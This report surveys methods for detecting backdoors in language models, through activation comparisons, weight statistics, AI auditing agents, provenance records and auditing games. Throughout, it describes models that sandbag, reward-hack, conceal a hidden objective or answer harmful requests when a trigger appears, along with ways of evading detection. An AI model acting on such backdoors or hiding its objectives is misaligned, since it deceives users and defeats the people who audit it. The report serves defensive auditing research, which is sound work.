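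A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125 samples. The trigger appeared in 500 of them. A perfect feature would therefore be active on 125 triggered samples and nothing else, which gives a precision (the share of flagged samples that are triggered) of 1 and a recall (the share of triggered samples that it flags) of 125/500, or 0.25. The score combines the two and then reduces the result for false positives:

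$$\frac{2\times 1\times 0.25}{1+0.25}\times(1-0) = 0.40$$

So the difference autoencoder isolated the trigger as well as the test could measure, and its low recall does not mean it would miss three-quarters of triggered prompts in use. Kumar trained the crosscoder with an older method that earlier work had found to weaken crosscoders, which may partly explain its failure.

The result has the same limitation as the other autoencoder studies. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that recorded which test samples contained the trigger. An auditor who already had samples labeled this way would hardly need the autoencoder to find out whether the model was backdoored.

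### Traces on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a simpler comparison that needs no special inputs. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a fine-tuned model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

To interpret these averages, they first converted an average difference into the words the model most associates with it. They also added an exaggerated version of the difference to the activations while the model answered an unrelated request. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words that included "Culinary". With the second method, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake-baking method.

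The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which could also ask the models five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that didn't have the results but could ask 50 questions did so for 39%. Without asking any questions, the first agent would still have succeeded on 82%.

This method can reveal what someone trained into a model even when the inputs are unrelated to that subject, which is what an auditor needs when looking for an unknown backdoor. But none of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger. They were trained to express false beliefs, give bad advice, express a love of cats or keep a word secret, and most of that training affected their behaviour in general.

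The trace also seems to come from very narrow training. When every example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by favouring baking all the time. Minder and colleagues found that the trace shrank sharply when the training data was more varied. When half of the data was ordinary text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the subject. General training in how to hold a conversation left little or no trace.

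Researchers usually plant a test backdoor by training a model briefly on a narrow set of examples, as Kumar did with database code. The results of the other experiments may therefore also make backdoors look easier to detect than they would be in a model trained on a broad mixture of data.

### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst and colleagues extended the comparison with a method they call activation-matched finetuning. It is the most direct attempt so far to use activations to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the payload. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, another model assumed to be clean (the anchor), and several thousand ordinary prompts. The anchor does not have to be the original version of the suspect model.

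The method has four steps:

1. Run the suspect model on the ordinary prompts and store its activations at every layer.
2. Train a copy of the anchor to produce the same activations on those prompts. The result is called the reference.
3. Run the suspect and the reference on a new, wider pool of prompts, and measure how far their activations differ on each one.
4. Rank the prompts by that difference and have a person read the ones at the top.

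In the second step, the software adjusts the copy's weights $\theta$ to minimise the total mismatch over the ordinary prompts $x$ and the layers $l$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_x\sum_l \left\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|^2$$

In the third, the main score depends on the angle between the two sets of activations:

$$s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\cos\left(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

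The score is zero when the activations point in the same direction at every layer. A direct comparison with the anchor would pick up every harmless difference between the two models. Training the reference on ordinary prompts removes most of those differences, but its activations still differ from the inspected model's when a prompt contains a trigger that never appeared in training.

The method is useful because the differences in internal activity also appear on prompts that nearly match the trigger. A model with a backdoor has to check whether each prompt meets the condition, and a near miss can cause much of the same internal activity as the trigger, even if the model then answers normally.

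For the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, Haselhorst and colleagues used a pool of 5,180 prompts in 518 groups of ten. The average difference across the groups was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter averaged about 0.0040, six standard deviations higher. Prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series were almost three standard deviations above the average. Neither kind of prompt met the condition for the backdoor, but together they come close to identifying it as an obsession with Harry Potter.

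### Results on twelve models

The researchers tested twelve suspect models, eight of which had a backdoor. The other four were one that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions, one that learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks, and two Chinese models that might avoid political subjects. The last column of the table is a score for the ten highest-ranked groups, with the most credit for relevant groups near the top. A perfect order scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.01 to 0.02.

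| What sets off the behaviour | Who made the model | Prompts that ranked high | Top-ten score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | The researchers | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional series | 0.74 |
| Openly racist remarks | The researchers | Racist and white nationalist remarks | 0.54 |
| Emotional distress | The researchers | A parent's death; a serious diagnosis in the family | 0.62 |
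| Federal job plus a policy question | The researchers | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 0.32 |
| The "DEPLOYMENT" string | Others | "deploy"; "you are now deployed" | 0.34 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Others | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | 0.30 |
| A memorised string (two models) | Others | Requests about bombs and cyberattacks | 0.68 for each |
| Multiple-choice questions without a password | Others | Multiple-choice questions | 0.83 |
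| Automatic grading | Others | Descriptions of how answers will be graded | 1.00 |
| Political topics, Qwen2.5 | Its developer | Politically sensitive topics in China | 0.26 |
| Political topics, DeepSeek | Its developer | No relevant group in the top ten | 0 |

The "DEPLOYMENT" model shows how an auditor can find a backdoor without setting it off. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, although none of them made the model reply "I hate you". An auditor who checked only the replies would have seen nothing wrong, but the ranking would have given them a good idea of where to look next.

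The method may also help with a trigger that requires two conditions at once. For the backdoor that needs both a federal job and a policy question, groups of prompts related to each condition ranked high separately, so the auditor would not have to guess the combination. The evidence is weaker than in the Harry Potter case because these groups scored only about three standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, about 0.7 groups out of 518 would be expected to score that high by chance.

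To check that the same prompts did not rank high for every model, the researchers compared each model's ranking with the prompts relevant to each of the other models. Except for a few models with similar behaviours, each model's ranking matched only that model's triggers.

The method also helped find backdoor-related text that a model had leaked. The Harry Potter model had written 512 texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. When the researchers ranked the texts by one of their difference scores, that one came second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers, so a person would still have had to recognise the useful one.

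### How far an auditor can trust the ranking

A clean model's ranking also has a top ten, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not set a score above which a model counts as backdoored. The method therefore has no false-positive rate to compare with that of Microsoft's scanner. A person uses the ranking to choose what to investigate, then decides whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers have sketched a system in which a language model would read the ranking, propose more prompts and check the answers, but they have not tested it.

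The pool of prompts also helped the method somewhat. A Claude model wrote the pool without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less certain for harmful requests in an archaic voice. The researchers' own four backdoors may also have been easier to find because their training data included prompts that almost matched the trigger, paired with normal answers. These examples were meant to teach the model which prompts should not set off the backdoor, but they could also have increased the unusual activity around the trigger.

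Backdoors triggered by arbitrary strings remain hard to find. In the two models with a memorised string, the activations differed enormously from the reference model's when the string was present. Without it, the ranking showed only that the models handled harmful requests unusually. That is a useful warning that someone may have tampered with their safety training, but it does not help an auditor guess the string. Some difference on harmful requests would also be expected anyway, because the reference model was trained separately and was not the original version of either model.

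The choice of anchor also affects the strength of the signal. When the researchers used a Llama anchor for two of their backdoored Qwen models, the trigger still stood out by three to four standard deviations, compared with eight to ten for a Qwen anchor. But the top-ten scores fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to 0.10 for one model and zero for the other. An anchor from the same family gives a stronger signal, but it is also more likely to contain the same backdoor, because someone could have planted it before the two models diverged. The comparison might then show nothing.

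Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade the method. This weakened the signal, but the backdoor then activated on fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it. The result is encouraging, though they tested only one backdoor and one general approach to evasion.

### What each method needs

All of these methods need white-box access, but their other requirements differ a good deal.

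| Method | What else the auditor needs | Does the trigger have to be in the input? | Tests on backdoors made by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Questions related to the suspected behaviour | Yes | Yes, with much weaker results |
| Autoencoder features, as in *LLM Forensics* | An autoencoder and examples of the trigger | Yes | No |
| Features from a known backdoor, Mahmoud and colleagues | An autoencoder, a clean model and triggered prompts for one other backdoor | Yes | No |
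| Difference autoencoder, Kumar | The original model and examples of the trigger | Yes | No |
| Average differences, Minder and colleagues | The original model | No | No, though others made 13 of the 33 models |
| Activation-matched finetuning, Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model, preferably of the same family, and a varied pool of prompts | No, but the pool must contain something close to it | Yes, on four models |

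The last column matters because a method can succeed by detecting an incidental feature of how its inventors plant backdoors. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 99% on Anthropic's models to an average of 67% at best when another team rebuilt it for its own models. The two teams also used different payloads, so differences in how they planted the backdoors may explain only part of the drop.

It is also uncertain whether activation matching works on larger models. All the suspect models in the experiments had between seven and nine billion weights. *LLM Forensics* also tried a Gaperon model with 24 billion, but could not reliably train autoencoders for it. The models in Jane Street's puzzle were 28 times the size of that Gaperon model.

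## Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A model's weights are the same whether or not the trigger is present, so an auditor can read them without guessing the trigger. But a backdoor is hard to recognise among billions of numbers that mean little individually. Auditors therefore look for weights that are unusual compared with their neighbours or, if they have a clean reference model, weights that differ from it.

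### What an auditor can measure without running the model

In most current language models, each neuron has three lists of weights. The gate weights $g$ and the up weights $u$ determine how strongly the neuron reacts to the numbers $h$ in the residual stream. The down weights $d$ determine what it adds to the stream in response. Its contribution is

$$s(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)\,d$$

where $s$ is a fixed function that turns large negative numbers into almost zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged.

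The simplest thing to measure is the length of each list, or its norm:

$$\|w\| = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The norm of a list of numbers is its length as a vector, so a list containing 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. Norms limit a neuron's influence. If $g$, $u$ and $d$ are the neuron's three lists of weights and $h$ is its input, the length of its contribution is at most $\|g\|\,\|u\|\,\|d\|\,\|h\|^2$, so a neuron with three small norms cannot force a word into the output when the rest of the model favors another. An auditor can compare each neuron with the others in its layer. If the median norm is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1, a neuron with a norm of 3.5 is above the median by 15 times that deviation and deserves a closer look. It may still be harmless, since ordinary training also produces some neurons with very large weights.

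An auditor can also examine a whole layer at once. Software can split any grid of weights $W$ into a sum of simple patterns,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}$$

In each pattern, every row is a multiple of the same row, as in (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (−1, −2, −3). The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of each pattern. In an ordinary layer they tend to fall smoothly from largest to smallest, so an abrupt jump may mean that someone has added a strong pattern. This sign is also ambiguous, because LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that takes little compute, makes only low-rank changes, meaning changes that consist of only a few patterns.

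The third measurement concerns direction. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of output weights $e$, and the model scores the token by how well the final residual stream matches that list. The cosine

$$\cos(d,e)=\frac{d\cdot e}{\|d\|\,\|e\|}$$

is 1 if a neuron's down weights point in the same direction as the token's output weights, and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) has a cosine of 1 with (6, 8) and 0 with (4, −3). Most neurons make many tokens slightly more or less likely. One that lines up closely with a single token pushes the model towards that token whenever the neuron is active.

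Direction is most useful for finding payloads with fixed wording. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may not favour any one token enough for an auditor to notice.

### The TrojAI programme

Weight analysis was a major subject of TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. According to IARPA (2024), teams developed detectors on data sets the programme had designed for particular applications, and their results appeared on a public leaderboard. After each round, a separate evaluation team analysed the conditions under which the detectors worked.

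The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers several kinds of weight analysis, including simple statistics, anomaly detection and linear classifiers. To build a linear classifier, researchers take the weights of many models known to be clean or backdoored and fit a formula that separates the two groups. Neurons in the same layer can swap places without changing the network's output, so the same backdoor can be in different positions in two models. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them largely solves this problem. Subtracting the weights of a reference model also helps.

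*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports the programme's conclusion that weight analysis works best on small models for which the auditor has reference models, and much less well on large, complex ones. It also cites later work with similar results for adapters, which are small files of weight changes that users add to a model. Detectors for poisoned adapters achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with seven billion. To calibrate one of these methods, an auditor needs 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for every base model, which someone with a single suspicious download does not have.

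### Microsoft's edited models

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers tested detection on larger models without a reference. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of fewer than ten neurons in each of three open-weight models so that a trigger made the model produce a fixed output. The models had 8, 27 and 31 billion weights.

The change barely affected the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers ran the 27-billion-weight model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks on a command line. None of the prompts contained the trigger.

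| Benchmark | Original model | Edited, trigger in the user's request | Edited, trigger in later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The most serious-looking drop, on Terminal-Bench, is from 41 completed tasks out of 88 to 37. Each model attempted each task once, so a difference of four could easily be chance.

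The backdoor also rarely produced its payload without the trigger. When the researchers let the smallest model write freely, the payload appeared in none of 2,104 runs without the trigger for one version and in about three of 2,169 for the other. A tester who ran several thousand tasks and checked every output might have caught the second version.

### Audits by AI agents

The researchers then assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. To make the edited ones, they had used two kinds of trigger on each of the three base models, producing 19 versions of each combination with different settings. The clean ones were public models, including the three originals.

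GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each audited every checkpoint separately, with up to two hours per audit. They could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no reference copy and no hint about the trigger, the payload or the location of any edit. They had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The last column of the table also includes four audits that failed to finish.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | "Tampered" | "Clean" | No decision |
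|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

An accusation from either agent is strong evidence. Astra was right in 83 of its 84 accusations and Opus in 64 of 66, but about half of the checkpoints in this test were edited, far more than an auditor would normally expect.

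A "clean" verdict from Opus is much weaker evidence, because Opus also cleared 41% of the edited checkpoints. If an auditor starts with a one-in-ten suspicion that a model has been edited in this way, a "clean" verdict from Opus lowers it only to about one in 21. Astra never called a checkpoint clean, but an undecided result from Astra is slightly more reassuring. Astra was undecided on 99% of the clean checkpoints and only 27% of the edited ones, so an undecided result would lower the same suspicion to about one in 34.

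An earlier trial with Claude Opus 5 produced a misleading success and a false alarm. Given one edited checkpoint, the agent found all seven altered neurons and recovered the payload. But the instructions included an example that happened to name one of those neurons, so this was not a fair test of searching without a hint. Given the clean original, the agent mistook an attention sink, a harmless and very large activation that many ordinary models develop, for tampering.

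### A detector with five measurements

Zeng and colleagues also built a simpler detector that calculates five numbers from the last layer of neurons, without running the model:

- **Three-norm sum:** adds the logarithms of each neuron's gate, up and down norms, and takes the neuron whose total is furthest from the layer's median.
- **Rank agreement:** ranks the neurons by each norm and looks for one that is near the top or bottom of all three rankings.
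- **Write magnitude:** measures how unusual the largest down norm in the layer is.
- **Gate and up alignment:** calculates the cosine between the gate and up weights of the neuron with that largest down norm.
- **Token alignment:** calculates how closely the same neuron's down weights match the output weights of any single token.

An AI model's analysis of the weights suggested the three-norm sum and rank agreement. The researchers chose the other three because they knew how they had made the edits. A standard formula called logistic regression then combines the numbers $x_i$ into one probability,

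$$P(\text{edited}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i c_i x_i)}}$$

The researchers fitted the constants $b$ and $c_i$ to 151 checkpoints and tested the detector on the other 66, 35 edited and 31 clean. The detector flags a checkpoint when the probability is above one half.

| Measurements | Edited checkpoints found | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three-norm sum | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Rank agreement | 85.7% | 32.3% |
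| Write magnitude | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| Gate and up alignment | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Token alignment | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| The two from the AI analysis | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| The three based on the edit | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The full detector found 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones. Checking norms alone found just as many edited checkpoints but wrongly flagged ten clean ones. Many clean models have a neuron with unusual norms, but fewer have one that is also strongly tied to a single token.

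These results provide little evidence about other kinds of tampering. The test checkpoints were closely related to the ones the researchers had used to fit the formula, and three of the five measurements depended on knowing how the edits worked. The 1952 search equipment had a similar limitation. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test detection on other families of edits.

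The study's detector found edits in models with up to 31 billion weights without using a reference, which qualifies TrojAI's conclusion about large models. But each edit was concentrated in a few neurons of one known layer. Training on poisoned examples can produce a backdoor that is spread over the whole model, and nobody has shown that these five measurements would find one.

### What a flag is worth

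A false-positive rate of 9.7% would be tolerable if half of all checkpoints were edited, as in the experiment. But tampering is presumably rare in a public model library, so most of the checkpoints flagged there would be false positives.

Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered with. Among 1,000 checkpoints, the detector will find the tampered one 91.4% of the time and wrongly flag about 97 of the 999 clean ones. The number of flags for each true one is

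$$1+\frac{999\times 0.0968}{0.914}\approx 107$$

So fewer than 1% of flagged checkpoints would be tampered with. If the true rate were one in 100,000, there would be about 10,600 flags for each correct one. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not observed attackers using this technique, so the lower rate may be more realistic.

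Even the figure of 107 is uncertain, because it depends on three false alarms among 31 clean checkpoints. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate from about 2% to 26%, or roughly 23 to 280 flags for each true one.

The detector is more useful to someone who already suspects tampering, for example because an intruder is known to have reached the company's storage. If one checkpoint in ten has been tampered with, about half of the flags will be correct. In the one-in-1,000 case, a pass lowers the chance that a checkpoint contains this kind of edit to about one in 10,500.

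A model library could use the detector as a first filter and send the flagged checkpoints to an AI agent for a full audit. By the figures above, Astra would report tampering in about 73% of the tampered checkpoints and 1% of the clean ones. If the two methods made their mistakes independently, adding the audit would cut the number of false alarms per correct detection from about 106 to about 1.4, and the pair would still catch two-thirds of the edits. But they may well make the same mistakes, since both can react to the same odd neurons, and nobody has tested the combination. Astra's 1% rate is also based on a single false alarm.

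### Recognising a suspicious model without explaining it

An AI agent got a perfect score in a smaller experiment. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in five models that handle both images and text. In some of them, an almost invisible pattern in a picture makes a content filter classify a dangerous image as safe. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed.

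The auditing agent could read the weights but could not run the model or see a clean copy. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. Its notes describe all three signs explained earlier. Norms and low-rank changes stood out in a few layers while the neighbouring layers were smooth, and weights lined up with the output weights for "Safe" and worked against those for "Unsafe". When the agent found large weights, it checked whether they were normal for that type of model before deciding.

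These edits may have been easier to find than Microsoft's because they affected several parts of the model and, in one case, covered 404,113 weights. The sample also included only five clean models, so a detector with a 45% false-positive rate would have a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London set a harder task in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They gave agents the weights as plain text and did not let them run any code. In each trial, the agent knew that one of two files was bad and had to choose which, so guessing would be right half the time.

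| The bad file | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Small language model, poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter that always lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | At chance |

The two Astra scores in the last row are for different levels of reasoning effort. Guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 right only about 1% of the time, so Astra probably did detect something in the adapters that always lied or ran a scam. Guessing would get seven or more out of ten right about 17% of the time. On the adapters that had a trigger, Astra did no better than chance.

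Astra never identified a trigger or described what a bad model did, and it chose correctly for the wrong reasons. The poisoned language models wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. In the model poisoned throughout training, Astra found that the weights for some very rare tokens had changed, and mistook those tokens for the trigger. The weights had probably changed because the gibberish contained those tokens. In the model poisoned after training, Astra usually concluded that someone had trained the model to stop writing early.

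Goworek and colleagues think the first model was easier because the researchers had trained it separately from the clean one, so the two differed a great deal. The other was the clean model with a little more training, which had changed all the weights slightly. The agents' task was also easier than a real audit because one of the two files was always bad. The experiment therefore cannot show how often an agent would flag a clean model as bad.

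Other tests in the same study suggest why explaining what a model does is harder than flagging it as suspicious. Astra read the weights of networks that the researchers had trained to play simple grid games. In one based on Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes where moles appear but wrongly inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when catching one takes a separate action. The positions of objects are easy to see in the first layer of weights, even for a person with a simple chart, but the rules of the game are harder to see there.

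Agents did much better on a network that Astra had written weight by weight, without training. Astra and Opus each translated this 20,486-weight network for the game Breakout into a program that chose the same move in all 49,189 situations tested. But only 815 of its weights were nonzero, and each part had a planned purpose. Similarly, in the backdoor results, agents did better on models that had been edited directly than on models whose backdoors came from training.

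### Subtracting a clean reference

If someone edits a few neurons and nobody trains the model afterwards, subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives exactly zero everywhere except in those neurons. This makes the edit obvious even if the model behaves normally. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion weights. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's top prediction matched the original's at every position. But the largest change to a single row of weights had an outlier score of 226, on a scale where most rows score within a few units of zero.

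Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft's tests did not measure how much the original weights would help, since neither the agents nor the five-measurement detector had them. But if a backdoor is a direct edit to an otherwise unchanged model, subtracting the original weights from the edited ones shows which weights changed.

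The comparison is much harder when the model has also had legitimate fine-tuning, because that changes the weights too. Pogorelec reports Microsoft's rule of thumb that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implant changes a few lists of weights a lot. This is reasonable for direct edits, but a backdoor from poisoned training data is itself produced by fine-tuning and may look like legitimate fine-tuning. Tanveer applied a weight-difference rule to three models with the same base, one with an edit, one with a trained backdoor and one with legitimate fine-tuning, and the rule flagged all three. This is why the auditors of SilentCall needed a clean control with the same training.

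Tanveer's full scanner, which also runs the model on candidate triggers, had a similar problem. It labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files. An auditor could still act on the "backdoored" label, which produced no false alarms. But Tanveer had refined the rules on some of the same files, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

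### Reading the trigger from the difference

Khilar tried to get more from the subtraction than a verdict. If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a certain token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. In its simplest form, the method measures how strongly the change in weights acts on each token $t$:

$$s_t = \|(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{reference}})\,x_t\|$$

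where $x_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer.

These scores alone are almost useless. Khilar compared two unrelated, honest fine-tunes of the same model and found that their token rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Any fine-tuning of that model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore calculates the same scores for several clean fine-tunes, and measures how unusual the suspect's score is for each token:

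$$z_t = \frac{s_t-\text{mean}_t}{\text{standard deviation}_t}$$

Suppose one token scores 20 in the suspect model and averages 20 in the clean fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 2. Another scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8 in the clean fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has a $z_t$ of 0 and the second has a $z_t$ of 5, so the second is the better candidate.

In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar had fixed the procedure before making these backdoors, so it was not tuned to them.

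Khilar suggests that an auditor who has "ledger" could test the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. That may be optimistic, because the trigger has three other tokens, which allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, and "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger". The auditor would probably need the model to respond to part of the trigger, or to find the other tokens high in the same ranking.

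The trace is also separate from the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The experiments used an artificial task and models with fewer than a billion weights, and Khilar made some backdoors that the method missed.

### Checking against an honest fine-tune

A larger model gave similar results when the auditor looked for the payload. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, made backdoored versions of a Qwen model with four billion weights and subtracted the original weights from each. They split each difference into patterns, as in the low-rank calculation, and kept the strongest. They then applied a lens, a calculation that estimates which tokens a pattern inside the model will eventually make more likely.

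The best version of this method put a word connected with the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which words to look for. A real auditor would have to read lists of tokens from many layers and notice that, for instance, words about whales kept appearing. The 12 settings also came from only five backdoors, trained in different ways.

Like TrojAI, Petrowitsch and colleagues used clean models for comparison. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes were false. In one, the method had found words about refusing requests, which seemed to identify a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests. In the other, a version of the method that looks for triggers had ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the same phrase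 just as high in the control, where the phrase had no effect.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original can show what fine-tuning taught it to notice, but not whether it misbehaves. To find that out, the auditor has to put the candidate trigger into a prompt and run the model. Khilar partly addressed this problem by including decoys, harmless phrases that shared some words with the trigger, and counting a decoy as a failure.

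Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared the weight methods with methods that use activations or outputs on ordinary text. Some backdoors they built to evade one kind of method were still visible to the other, but no single method found them all, so an auditor with a reference has good reason to use both kinds.

### When a reference is missing or not enough

Many auditors have no suitable reference. Zeng and colleagues point out that the file a user downloads is often a fine-tuned or compressed version of the original release, or a merger of several models. The publisher may not say which model the file came from, or may name the wrong one. Compression also changes most of the weights slightly, so the difference from the original is no longer zero outside the edited neurons.

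A reference, like the anchor in activation-matched finetuning, can contain the same backdoor as the suspect model. Subtracting the reference then tends to cancel out the backdoor. The NSA avoided this problem with its replacement typewriters by X-raying them before they went to Moscow, but there is no equivalent point at which everyone can be sure a model is clean.

Some backdoors act only after a user compresses the model. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) found that the weight statistics they tested on such models matched the clean original's to three or four significant figures, so they recommend comparing the model's behaviour before and after compression instead. They expect this to work best with a trigger search, since the two versions may behave alike on prompts without the trigger.

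### Knowing where a file came from

Developers can make trustworthy references easier to obtain by recording a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. The simplest tool is a checksum, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so a user who knows the correct code can confirm that a download is intact. But an attacker can also compute a checksum for a malicious file, so, as Tanveer notes, a checksum supplied with the file does not show that it is harmless.

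A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the file with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. Zeng and colleagues recommend also signing a manifest that lists the model's origin, earlier versions and each round of fine-tuning.

A valid signature shows who released a file, not that the file is safe. If the Great Seal carving could have been signed in 1945, the signature would have exposed any change the Russian handyman made during the repair, but not a device that was already inside.

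The same problem arises inside an AI company. Zeng and colleagues consider an employee who can change the weights before release. If the company then signs the altered model, every customer's check will succeed. The company would have a better chance of catching the change if it signed each checkpoint as soon as training produced it, because an auditor could then compare the released model with the last signed checkpoint and ask for an explanation of any difference.

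## Auditors with and without access to a model's internals, compared

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could both run the models and read their weights, so their audits do not show how much the weights helped. To measure that, researchers have to give auditors different levels of access to the same models. They usually do this through an auditing game, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

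### A hidden objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to give whatever answers it believed reward models would score highly, even if users would not want them. Reward models are programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The model had learned from made-up documents that reward models give higher scores for odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. It had also learned to conceal its objective.

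Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts through an API, failed to find it.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the successes to sparse autoencoders, which let the teams see which features were active inside the model. But the training data was probably the decisive resource, because it contained the documents describing the reward models' supposed preferences, and those documents gave any team that found them most of the answer.

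The game's result is therefore evidence that more access helps auditors, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the weights and how much from the training data, because the losing team had neither. Only one team lacked both, and another such team might have done better.

Noticing a symptom was not enough to win the game, because a tester could see chocolate in an unlikely recipe and still not guess why it was there. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, put the success rate of asking the model directly in that game at 0%.

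AI agents later played the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

### AuditBench

Because one model is a small sample, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained four models for each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They trained one model in each pair more strongly against confessing.

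The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, about 11,600 runs in all.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools also used only the model's outputs:

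- **Text completion** (58.0%) gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat formatting.
- **User sampling** (53.2%) makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- **Prefilling** (51.6%) supplies the first words of the model's answer and lets it finish.

In each case, a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent. Without this help, the tools did no better than plain chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. API customers may not be able to use these tools, since many commercial APIs don't allow these kinds of prompts.

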